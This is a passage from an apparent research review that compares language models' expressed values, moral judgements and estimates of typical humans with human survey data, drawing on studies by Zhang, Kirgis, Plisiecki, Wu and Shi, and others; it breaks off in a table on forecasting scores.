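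A value's score depends on which questions are labeled with it and on how readily people agree with those questions, so the order of values within one of these profiles means little. Other evidence doesn't support stimulation as a leading value. In Chetvergov and colleagues' comparison of four methods, it never ranked above sixth. Even within their free-text method, the leading value changed with the collection of situations used. Security led in collections about AI risk and moral choices, conformity in one about daily dilemmas, and benevolence in the Value Portrait collection.

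The labels affect the size and direction of the gap Zhang and colleagues found, but they could not have created it. If a model's average answer to each question had matched people's, its scores would have matched too, whatever the labels. So the evidence that models answer the survey differently from people is stronger than the evidence about which values account for the difference. To test whether the models' answers are idealised, researchers would need to ask people what an ideal person would value, as well as what they value themselves.

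### Which wrongs do models judge more harshly?

The direction of the difference is clearer in moral judgements. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses a theory associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which traces moral intuitions to six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In surveys of Americans, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly.

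Kirgis gave 21 models from six developers 116 short scenarios, each describing a violation of one moral foundation or merely of a social convention. In one care scenario, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis assigned the models no role and sent each scenario in a separate query. The models rated each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The human ratings came from a 2015 study by Clifford and colleagues, whose sample Kirgis describes as nationally representative of American adults.

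For each foundation f and developer p, Kirgis calculated

Δ(f, p) = average of (model's rating − average human rating)

over that developer's models and the scenarios for that foundation. This is an actual gap, A − H, measured in moral severity. Averaged across models, it was positive for care, fairness and liberty and negative for loyalty, authority and sanctity. The largest gap was on loyalty, which the models judged more leniently than people did, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient.

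A general tendency to rate harshly or mildly cannot explain this pattern, because it would have moved the ratings for all six foundations in the same direction. The models' ratings put the foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness as people's ratings did. They differ from Americans' ratings mainly in the size of the gaps between foundations.

The models' judgments only partly resemble those of liberals. The theory predicts that care and fairness go together, but models that were strict about care tended to be strict about authority and sanctity, with no strong link to fairness. Kirgis suggests this may be because every developer tries to prevent toxic output, whatever else its models prioritise. Training for honesty, rather than a generally liberal outlook, might also explain the models' leniency on loyalty, since the two values often conflict, as when an employee speaks frankly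 about their company. Kirgis offers this as a hypothesis, and the scenarios don't test it.

For almost every developer, the larger and newer models were further from the human ratings. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings than recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newest models in the sample date from early 2025, so the trend may not have continued. The human ratings also come from a single sample from ten years earlier, and Kirgis calls for several samples before drawing strong conclusions about alignment.

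### Do the differences appear in everyday tasks?

People can rate privacy as important and still choose the cheaper shop that sells their data. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on such choices in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They wrote 30 tasks that an assistant might receive, such as choosing a flight, editing an email or working out a tip. None mentioned values. Six models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic did each task 100 times, and 100 American crowdworkers did each task once.

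On all 30 tasks, at least some of the six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers, and on 21 tasks all six did. The gap is less uniform than these counts suggest. When a shop that protects customers' data charged $15 for a battery and one that sells their data charged $12.50, every model chose the more private shop every time, and 70% of the people chose it too. The models agreed with the majority, but the difference between 100% and 70% is still statistically significant. A respondent with one stable preference will often differ significantly from a group whose members disagree.

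On other tasks the models differed from one another. When buying fruit or choosing a flight, some picked the costlier option more often than people did and others less often. Every model's average tip was below the human average, and no model suggested fewer gender options than people did:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit from a farmers' market for $50 instead of a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%; the other five at most 5% |
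| Choose the most eco-friendly flight, at a higher price | 28% | Claude and Llama 3 about 50%; the others 0–17% |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Gender options suggested for a survey | Median of 4 | GPT-3.5 also 4; the other five at least 6 |

Some of these differences are weak evidence about values. A low tip, for example, might reflect poor knowledge of American custom. In the choice tasks, all six models changed their choices substantially when Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options, although no order produced the human pattern. The crowdworkers' choices were also hypothetical, and some people who picked the ethical option might not have paid for it with their own money. H here comes from 100 people recruited online, so it is only a rough estimate even for the United States.

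The tasks revealed a kind of difference that questionnaire scores for values like tradition or universalism would not predict. When asked to correct the grammar of a note written in Pittsburgh dialect, 76% of people kept the regional words, whereas Gemini and Claude always removed them and Llama 3 nearly always did.

### What do assistants express in real conversations?

In ordinary use, an assistant expresses values mostly through how it helps. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied these values in users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025. Of 700,000 conversations, they kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the values that the user and the assistant expressed. Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with the values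 named for the assistant in 98.8% of cases.

The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Among users, the most common was authenticity, at only 3.8%. These figures don't show a gap between Claude's values and those of people in general, because people asking a chatbot for help are not a survey sample or a cross-section of any population. The two groups of figures also reflect different roles, since users were asking for help and Claude was giving it, and a human help-desk employee would also express a good deal of professionalism.

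Huang and colleagues also counted a user's values only if the user stated them, whereas they counted values that Claude's responses merely implied. This is partly why Claude averaged 4.0 values per conversation and users 1.48. Some of the values attributed to Claude may really be the user's. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same one in 20.1% of cases. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion might count as one of Claude's values, a problem Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

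Requests that Claude opposed are more informative because it was not following the user's lead. Claude strongly resisted users' values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content. It then tended to state principles such as harm prevention and honesty explicitly. These cases suggest a concern about harm that goes beyond serving users well. They do not show whether Claude is more concerned than people would be, because nobody gave people the same requests.

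*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that GPT-4o and human readers drew from the same stories in several languages. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, 35.9% of the human ones expressed none of the ten Schwartz values, compared with 2.6% of GPT-4o's. When Gemini labelled them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. People expressed recognisable values less often than GPT-4o under both labellers, but the rates differed greatly between labellers. People and the model could have the same priorities and still differ in how explicitly they state them, so these rates should not be read as A − H.

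### Which findings agree?

The clearest finding across instruments is that assistants differ from one another. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the models' distances from the human mean range from 0.410 to 1.505. Kirgis found that models tended to judge alike only when they came from the same developer. Arunasalam and colleagues found significant differences between models on 27 of their 30 tasks, and on seven of those every model differed from every other. An actual gap measured for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even a later version of the same model.

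There is tentative agreement that models put less weight on authority, loyalty and convention than surveyed people do. Schwartz's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) are the nearest equivalents to the foundations that Kirgis's models rated less severely. In Zhang and colleagues' results, conformity is in the average respondent's top three values but in the top three of only two models, and no model has security or tradition in its top three. This is suggestive at best, given the problems with the labels and because conformity's rank depended heavily on the method in Chetvergov and colleagues' results.

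Findings on concern for other people are less consistent. The models in Kirgis's study were stricter than Americans about harm and unfairness, and Claude's resistance to harmful requests is compatible with that. In Zhang and colleagues' profiles, benevolence does not rank first for any model, and the everyday tasks show no common direction on generosity or the environment. Only Zhang and colleagues' study finds high stimulation, and that result could largely be a product of the study's labels.

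The size of the gap also depends on the choice of H. Kirgis and Arunasalam et al. compared models only with Americans, so a model that is lenient about disloyalty by American standards might be unremarkable elsewhere. Changing the country would probably shrink some of these gaps, but it would not remove the gap in the global data, where most models are further from their closest country than any two countries are from each other.

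## What changes when the same model answers as a typical human?

Models agree with each other much more when they answer as a typical human than when they answer as assistants, so the perceived gap, A − E, must differ from model to model. It is harder to say which values account for the gap, because the largest comparison of the two kinds of answer reports how much models differ from each other, not the average value profile under each prompt.

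### How much more do the models agree?

Plisiecki and colleagues included a human-simulation prompt to compare how models describe themselves with how they describe other people. They gave 50 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, the items of 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, relationships, values and well-being. Thirty of the items measure Schwartz values. Each query contained one item, and each model normally answered it once per prompt.

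Besides the neutral and human-simulation prompts, Plisiecki and colleagues wrote an "LLM analog" prompt in case the neutral one led to too many refusals. In it, they told the model to answer as itself, to use whatever in its own processing came closest to the human experience in the item, and to give a best estimate instead of refusing.

| Prompt | Respondent | Unusable answers | Typical variance between models |
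|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not specified | 7.1% | 0.87 |
| Human simulation | A prototypical human | 3.1% | 0.34 |
| LLM analog | The model as itself | 3.3% | 1.04 |

The third prompt, the LLM analog, also gave detailed instructions, but the variance was about 20% higher than with the neutral prompt. This suggests that detailed instructions alone are not enough to make models agree. The human role itself is the most likely cause of the agreement seen with the human prompt, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

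For each item i, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated a variance ratio. In the notation used here,

π_i = Var(A_i) / Var(E_i)

where A_i stands for the models' ratings of the item with the neutral prompt, E_i stands for their ratings as a typical human, and each variance is taken across models. A ratio above 1 means that the models disagree more as assistants. The items with high ratios were not just a product of the models chosen. When Plisiecki and colleagues split the models at random into two groups of 25 and ranked the items separately in each, the two rankings correlated at 0.575 on average.

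The variance ratio doesn't show the direction of the gap. Suppose four models rate a statement 1, 3, 3 and 5 with the neutral prompt. If they rate it 3, 4, 4 and 5 when answering as a typical human, the average perceived gap is −1. If they instead rate it 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average perceived gap is +1. The variance ratio is 4 in both cases.

A high ratio does show that the gap varies. When the same models answer under both prompts, the standard deviations (SD) must satisfy

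SD(A − E) ≥ SD(A) − SD(E)

For the Schwartz item "I value my creativity and individuality", the variance of the models' neutral ratings is 13.0 times that of their ratings as a typical human, which makes the standard deviation 3.6 times as large. The perceived gap between a model's two ratings must then have a standard deviation at least 72% as large as that of the neutral ratings, so no single figure for the gap could describe all 50 models.

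Some of this spread is due to chance. Three items appeared twice in the questionnaires with identical wording, and the models gave the same rating both times in only 70.5% of cases under the neutral prompt.

### What do the assistants disagree about?

Plisiecki and colleagues also looked for a common pattern in the neutral answers. They first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, giving more weight to items that varied together across models. This produced a table with a row for each of the 50 models and a column for each of the 45 questionnaires. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that best captures the differences between models.

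The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in the table, and the second explained 12.0%. If the 45 questionnaires were unrelated, the first component of a table this size would explain roughly 8% by chance. Much of the variation between models across the questionnaires therefore lies along a single dimension, which Plisiecki and colleagues call the Pinocchio dimension. Models from the same developer can be far apart on it. GPT-5.4 Pro has the lowest score, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scores 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores −7.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 5.5.

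Since the component comes only from neutral answers, it describes how assistant profiles differ from each other. To connect it with the human role, Plisiecki and colleagues gave each model a second score:

S_m = Σ w_i z_mi / Σ w_i, with w_i = log π_i

Here z_mi is model m's neutral rating of item i, rescaled so that 0 is the average across models, and the sums cover items with a variance ratio above 1. An item counts for more if answering as a human removes more of the disagreement about it. This score correlates at 0.864 with the component. Some of the correlation arises because both use the same neutral answers, and Plisiecki and colleagues describe the result as an in-sample check.

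Their first interpretation of the component is that models differ in how readily they claim inner experience. An assistant might reject the statement "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" and still predict that a typical human would agree with it. If so, models would disagree less on such items when answering as a typical human. The second interpretation is social desirability, meaning that some models give answers that flatter themselves more than others do.

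To test both readings, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 of the items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray the respondent. An item's correlation with the component tended to be higher the more the item concerned inner life (r = 0.225) and lower the more flattering it was to agree with (r = −0.385). Both relations remained when Plisiecki and colleagues entered all six properties in one regression. Models with high scores on the component thus tend to claim more experience and to portray themselves less favourably.

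The six properties together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component. One of them, how much an item depends on specifically human circumstances, could have separated claims about experience from plain facts about human life, but it failed as a control because the students who rated it hardly agreed with each other. For example, an assistant may reject "It helps to turn to my romantic partner in times of need" (variance ratio 12.8) because it has no partner, regardless of how it was trained to respond to claims about feelings.

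The results also fit a simpler explanation, that some models tend to agree with statements regardless of content. The formula for S_m gives positive weight to both "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Feels little sympathy for others", since both have ratios of about 13. A model that agrees with both gets a high score, though a consistent respondent would agree with only one. The same tendency could also produce the link with social desirability. Most models probably agree with flattering statements anyway, so the tendency would show mainly on unflattering ones.

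Some items appear to contradict this explanation but may fit it. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations, including "How I dress is important to me" and "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", come from one questionnaire on motivation. Its standard scale runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that scale, a low number meant agreement, and the seven items follow the same pattern as the positive ones.

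The models' ranking also depends on how they are asked about themselves. When Plisiecki and colleagues applied the same item weights to answers from the LLM-analog prompt, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.482 with the one from the neutral prompt. A model that denies having any feelings under a neutral prompt may rate the same items quite differently when invited to look for an analogue. Researchers who report A − E therefore need to state which prompt they used to measure A.

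### Which values would the gap affect?

The three explanations lead to different predictions about the Schwartz values. The table shows the expected direction of the perceived gap after centring, leaving out centring's small side effects on other values.

| Explanation | Hedonism | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant avoids claiming feelings | A below E | Little difference | Little difference |
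| The assistant gives flattering answers | Unclear | A above E | A below E |
| The assistant agrees more, or less, with everything | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |

A reluctance to claim feelings should affect hedonism items most. Universalism items cover values such as justice and nature, which a respondent can hold without reporting a feeling. So if models rate these items much higher as assistants than as typical humans, that reluctance cannot be the whole explanation. Centring ratings on each respondent's mean should mostly remove a tendency to agree with everything.

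The second row has a rival explanation that questionnaires cannot rule out. An assistant that really gives more weight to justice than to power would produce the same ratings as one that only gives flattering answers. Telling them apart requires evidence from choices the assistant makes when nobody has asked about values.

Plisiecki and colleagues report variances and correlations, not average ratings for each value, so their results do not show which row is closest to the truth. Anyone could use their released data to calculate A − E on the 30 Schwartz items, but the result might not represent all 50 models. Only 35 gave a usable answer to every item under the neutral prompt, and models that skip items may differ from those that don't. With one rating per item, the gap for any single model would be much less reliable than an average across models.

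The average profiles that Rozen and colleagues report for GPT-4-0314 do not fit the explanation that the assistant gives flattering answers. The model ranked caring high when it played named people but not when it had no role, and an assistant that gave flattering answers should have ranked it high in both cases. But this evidence comes from only one old and inconsistent model.

### Does the imagined human drift towards an ideal?

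When a model answers as a typical human, it may also portray that human's values as closer to an ideal than real people's are. This would understate the difference between typical humans and an assistant whose values are already close to that ideal.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, tested for such a drift in GPT-4. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where experiments suggest that the first example people think of reflects both what is common and what is good. For 40 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, they asked GPT-4 for the average, for the ideal, and for the first number that came to mind. Each question went to the model ten times in a separate context. They then calculated the shift of the spontaneous answer:

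α = (C_a − C_s) × sign(C_a − C_i)

where C_a is the average GPT-4 gave, C_i is the ideal, and C_s is the spontaneous sample. The sign term is 1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α therefore always means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between average and ideal gives a normalised shift, which is 0 for a sample at the average and 1 for a sample at the ideal. In one run with television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5, so the normalised shift was 0.67.

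GPT-4 gave consistent answers for 36 of the 40 quantities, and for 24 of those the sample was on the ideal side (p = 0.033). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which checks for a lean in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.065, but the samples themselves are a much bigger problem than the choice of test.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
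| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Students cheating on an exam (%) | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Times a person swears in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Cups of coffee in a day | 1.85 | 2.8 | 2.52 |

GPT-4's sample for daily calories was 3.7, which is nobody's ideal. Of the 36 samples, 25 lie between 2.45 and 3.8, although the averages range from below 1 to 2,400. GPT-4 seems to have treated the request as one for any number at all, at least for many of the quantities. Because the ideal is lower than the average in 30 of the 36 cases, a habit of giving small numbers looks like a preference for the ideal. A program that always answered "3" would be on the ideal side of the average in 26 cases, two more than GPT-4.

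The prompts' wording is another weakness. The prompt for the average was about how much television a person "watches", while the prompts for the ideal and the sample were both about the amount "for a person to watch". The sample prompt was close to the ideal prompt without the word "ideal", so a recommendation might be a reasonable answer to it.

A second experiment, on an invented hobby called "glubbing", avoids the problem of favourite numbers. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, each with a grade from A+ to D−. The hours were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one version, the prompt described the hobby as healthy and gave long hours the best grades, while in another, short hours got the best grades. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for either the average or the first number that came to mind, 100 times for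 each version.

The averages GPT-4 reported did not differ significantly from the numbers in the list, whether the better grades went to higher or lower hours. But its spontaneous samples moved towards the better grades. The researchers knew the true average and could reverse the ideal while keeping the hours the same. A habit of answering "3", or any other particular number, would have affected both versions equally, so it could not have moved the samples in opposite directions.

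The hobby experiment therefore gives better evidence that a model can report an average correctly and still produce examples that lean towards an ideal. It does not show that this happens when the prompt doesn't indicate what is good. When long hours were graded highly, the prompt included a statement that doctors advise patients to do as much of the hobby as possible, and GPT-4 may have treated this as a hint about which number to give.

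A larger version of this work, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), reports that samples shift from the statistical norm towards an ideal in fields such as public health and economic trends. The summary of its results, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports testing 500 concepts and 15 models. When GPT-4 acted as a doctor, the recovery times it recommended for patients were shorter than its own stated average more often than chance would predict. The larger number of concepts makes a chance result unlikely, but it does not rule out a shared artefact. Ruling that out would require the samples to rise and fall with the averages, and most samples in the first version did not.

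These experiments are relevant to E, even though none of them used a value questionnaire or told the model to be a typical human, because a researcher can obtain E either as a forecast or by role-play, and a role-played answer is more like a spontaneous sample than a reported average. To use invented numbers, a model might forecast a centred benevolence score of 0.3 for a typical human, while its ideal is 1.1. If role-play moves the answer a quarter of the way to the ideal, E becomes 0.5. For an assistant that scores 1.0, the perceived gap is then 0.7 using the forecast and 0.5 using role-play. Only survey data could show which estimate is more accurate.

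### Does a human role also change behaviour?

A prompt that changes a model's ratings may have much less effect on what it does in a task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as a goal, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and sees whether the recipe was right. Players make 144 free choices and earn nothing extra for learning any particular recipe, so their choices show which goals they pursue when nobody sets one.

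Each model played 50 times with the ordinary instructions. Molinaro and colleagues then repeated the experiment, this time prompting the model to act as a human participant. The prompt described the conditions of the original study, including that the participants were university students.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as participant | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini as participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
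| Picked the same potion as on the last turn | 54% | 93% | 95% | 53% | 33% |
| Picked an easier, two-ingredient potion | 61% | 93% | 92% | 62% | 55% |
| Got the recipe right | 40% | 87% | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| Repeats of one cycle through all six potions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 10.3 |

GPT-5 behaved almost identically whether or not the prompt described it as a student. It usually found one easy recipe and kept making it. Qwen3 32B, a smaller open-weight model, hardly changed either. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed, but on several measures it became less like the participants. It repeated potions about as often as they did without the human role, but with the role it worked through all six in a fixed order, on average five times as often as the participants did.

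The human role also widened the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in how often they repeated a potion, from 40 percentage points to 62, whereas it made models more alike on questionnaires. The difference in tasks may explain this. A model needs to predict only one answer when it rates a statement as a typical human, and its training text contains a great deal of what people say about themselves. The game requires it to reproduce how a student explores, gets bored and goes back to practise over 144 turns, which people rarely write down.

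The game does not measure values directly, because no choice of potion is more caring or more traditional than another. University students in a laboratory are also a narrow sample of typical humans. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model prompted to act as a person will act on the priorities it attributes to people.

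## How accurate are models' estimates of typical humans?

The perceived gap between an assistant and a typical human is only as reliable as the model's estimate of the human. The estimation error, E − H, is the difference between that estimate and survey data. Much of the evidence about this error concerns topics related to values, such as the motives people attribute to each other and their attitudes to work.

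### How can an estimate be wrong?

A model's estimate of typical humans can have the wrong average. For example, it might rate a typical person's concern for others half a point too high. Even if the average is right, the estimate can have too little spread if the imagined people all give moderate answers and real people don't. Zhang and colleagues describe five types of survey respondent. One type scores near zero on stimulation and another scores 0.85, so no single imagined person can represent both.

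An average can be wrong because the model learned mostly about an unrepresentative population, such as people who write a lot online. The assistant's own values may also leak into its picture of everyone else. A simple way to write such a leak is

E = H + λ(A − H) + b

where λ is how far the estimate has moved from people towards the assistant, as a share of the whole distance, and b is the error from all other causes. If λ is 0.25 and b is zero, the perceived gap is three quarters of the actual gap.

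| Problem | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Shifted average | Errors in the same direction across repeated runs and prompt wordings |
| Too little spread | Fewer extreme answers than in the survey, even if the averages match |
| Unrepresentative population | Small errors for some countries or groups and large ones for others |
| Leak from the assistant | Models with different assistant profiles also give different estimates of people |

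A leak is the hardest of these to detect. Finding that E − H is large for the same values as A − H doesn't prove a leak, because both differences contain H. If a survey puts benevolence too low, for example, both differences go up even with no leak. Comparing many models on one item is safer, because H is then the same for all of them.

Plisiecki and colleagues' results put a rough limit on this kind of leak. The typical variance between models fell from 0.87 to 0.34 when they answered as humans, so λ can't be above √(0.34/0.87), or about 0.63, if the other influences on E are unrelated to A. For the item on creativity, where the variance ratio was 13.0, the limit is 0.28. These limits cover only differences between assistants. If every assistant gives unusual weight to honesty, for example, that priority could leak into every model's estimate without making the estimates differ.

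### Do models attribute the same motives as people?

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tested how simulated respondents judge a whistleblower. In the scenario, a physician named Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. Dr Bauer then tells nobody, reports it inside the clinic, reports it to the authorities or goes to a national newspaper. Respondents rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives on a scale from 1 to 6, with three statements each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

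The human ratings came from two samples in an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one, 125 people imagined learning of the events directly, and in the other, 742 people imagined hearing about them some time later. Wu and Shi gave both versions to Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, with 200 simulated respondents for each ending. They drew each respondent's age, gender and student status to match the human sample. The model's ratings are therefore a form of E, and the ratings from the two human samples are H.

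When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the simulated respondents rated concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. They rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did in all four endings. Their duty ratings nearly matched people's when Dr Bauer reported inside the clinic but were 1.36 points too high when the story went to the newspaper. Four recent Claude models and five models from an earlier study by Wu and Shi showed much the same pattern.

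When Dr Bauer kept quiet, the simulated respondents rated even duty and concern for others lower than people did, by 0.37 and 0.85 points, so a habit of rating everyone kindly would not explain these results. The simulated respondents also reproduced part of the human ordering. Like people, they gave the highest ratings for a wish to harm when Dr Bauer went to the press.

The gap was wider when respondents used their own words. In another part of the earlier study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers, and wrote why he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending of the story. A wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues appeared in 8.5 to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the ending, and in 0 to 1% of Gemma's completions. Gemma's figure rose to 55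 to 93% when Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, but was 0 to 7% when they instead added a sentence about moving an armchair.

The opening words may have affected some of the other motives Gemma named. "Wanted to" leads more naturally to a goal than to a duty, and Gemma named duty in 35% of cases, while people named it in 72 to 74%. The wording is a poor explanation for the absence of malice, because "wanted to" also leads naturally to a wish to harm.

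### Is the malice missing or withheld?

A low rating could mean that the model barely represents malice internally, or that it represents malice but the rating doesn't reflect it. To tell which, Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activations just before it answered. For each motive, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one pattern in the activations. The training data were 70 everyday events, such as reporting someone to a coach or landlord, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive.

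They then put probe readings and ratings on a common scale:

I = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the probe's score or the rating for Dr Bauer, s₁ is the average for the training texts that state the motive, and s₀ is the average for those that state its opposite. Self-interest counts as the opposite of concern for others, and a wish to harm as the opposite of duty. A reading of 1 means the motive is as clear as in the average training text that states it.

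| Motive | Probe, reported in clinic | Rating, reported in clinic | Probe, reported to authorities | Rating, reported to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings roughly matched the probe readings for self-interest and the wish to harm, where both were low, but were well above them for duty and concern for others. Wu and Shi conclude that the model has only a weak internal signal for malice and exaggerates virtue in its reports.

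A check on the harm probe gives the first conclusion good support. When the scenario stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so the probe could detect the motive when present. But some withholding remains possible. The differences of 0.12 and 0.15 in the last row are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they correspond to about 0.3 to 0.4 rating points, while the gap from people's ratings is 0.47 to 0.97. The self-interest probe is less convincing. A sentence about two doctors competing for a position raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03, so the probe may miss self-interest that a text only implies.

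The excess for duty may partly come from the scale. When the scenario stated that Dr Bauer hoped to advance his career, the rating for self-interest was 1.13 to 1.30, while the probe reading was only 0.57 to 0.68. That excess is about as large as the one for duty, and a tendency to exaggerate virtue would not explain it. The result for concern for others is harder to explain by the scale. Its probe reading reached 0.67 and 0.78 in two endings when the scenario stated the motive, but stayed below 0.1 in the original versions in the table, where the rating was close to 0.8.

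Wu and Shi also changed the activations directly by adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for a motive and for its opposite. A large enough shift towards harm brought both the harm and self-interest ratings close to the human level. But it also increased the overestimate of concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points, and no single shift reproduced the whole human profile.

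This study gives detailed evidence of one kind of estimation error, but only indirect evidence about values. All the ratings concern one whistleblower, and Wu and Shi could examine the activations of only one model. Respondents also judged another person's motives, and someone who sees little malice in a whistleblower doesn't necessarily value benevolence more than others do. The assistant's own values could have made the ratings charitable, but every prompt assigned a persona, so there are no ratings from the assistant itself to compare them with. Giving the models the same items without a persona would be an easy way to test this.

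### Can a model predict a mistaken belief?

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports a much better result. Its human data came from 129,902 people in 125 countries, who said whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight climate change and what share of others in their country they thought would do the same. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed that only 43% were, so a model has to reproduce this underestimate to predict their perceptions accurately.

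Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models for the average belief in each country. One prompt gave only the country's name, while others added facts, including the share of people who were actually willing. The errors in the table are average distances from the survey in percentage points. The last column shows how much the models, when given every fact, predicted that people would underestimate others' willingness. The average underestimate in the survey was 28.7 points.

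| Model | Error with country name only | Error with actual willingness added | Predicted underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

With every fact included, Claude's predicted underestimates correlated at 0.77 with the real ones. Its error on held-out sets of countries was 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.8 points for a regression trained on the other countries' answers, even though Claude had no such examples in its prompt.

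The other two models became less accurate when they received the true willingness. Their predictions followed that number too closely and so portrayed people as better informed about each other than they are. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a similar problem in four models' predictions of life satisfaction. Compared with survey data, the predictions gave too little weight to how free people feel and too much to unemployment and poor health.

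All four models in the climate study made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, as we would expect if they had learned from an unrepresentative population. Memorization could explain some of the accuracy, because the survey came out before Claude's training data ended. Powdthavee and Geiger consider this unlikely, partly because swapping the country names while keeping the other facts barely changed the errors. Prompts about a typical human's values usually include no such facts, so the closer comparison is with the errors models made when given only a country's name.

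A model's accuracy may also depend on what it is asked to predict. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. But when the models inferred someone's preferences from their choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the inferences people made. People also assume that others are rational, so the model matched how people interpret each other better than how they behave.

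Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) later found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The models were giving their own answers, not predicting how people would respond. Models are not always reliable about what people think of each other, as the whistleblower ratings show.

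### Do models beat simpler predictions?

An estimate can look accurate and still be no better than assuming that each person answers like other people. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 47 ordinary generative models and 14 "decision models" against that assumption. Decision models are a new type that returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. The study used a 68-item survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work and organisational change, and gave the models the real profiles of 100 of them, including age, education and position.

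They scored each forecast against the person's real answer:

RPS = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (F_k − O_k)²

RPS stands for ranked probability score, and lower scores are better. K is the number of points on the scale, and F_k is the forecast probability of an answer of k or lower. O_k is 1 if the real answer was k or lower and 0 if not.

A forecast with too little spread can score worse even if it has no other error. Suppose 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20% of people choose points 1 to 5 on a scale. A forecaster who gives these percentages for everyone scores 0.144 on average (lower is better). One who always predicts a 4 with certainty scores 0.20, which is 39% worse, despite being right about the most common answer.

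| Forecast | Compared with other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the person's profile | 1% better |
| Decision models' probabilities | 6–55% worse |
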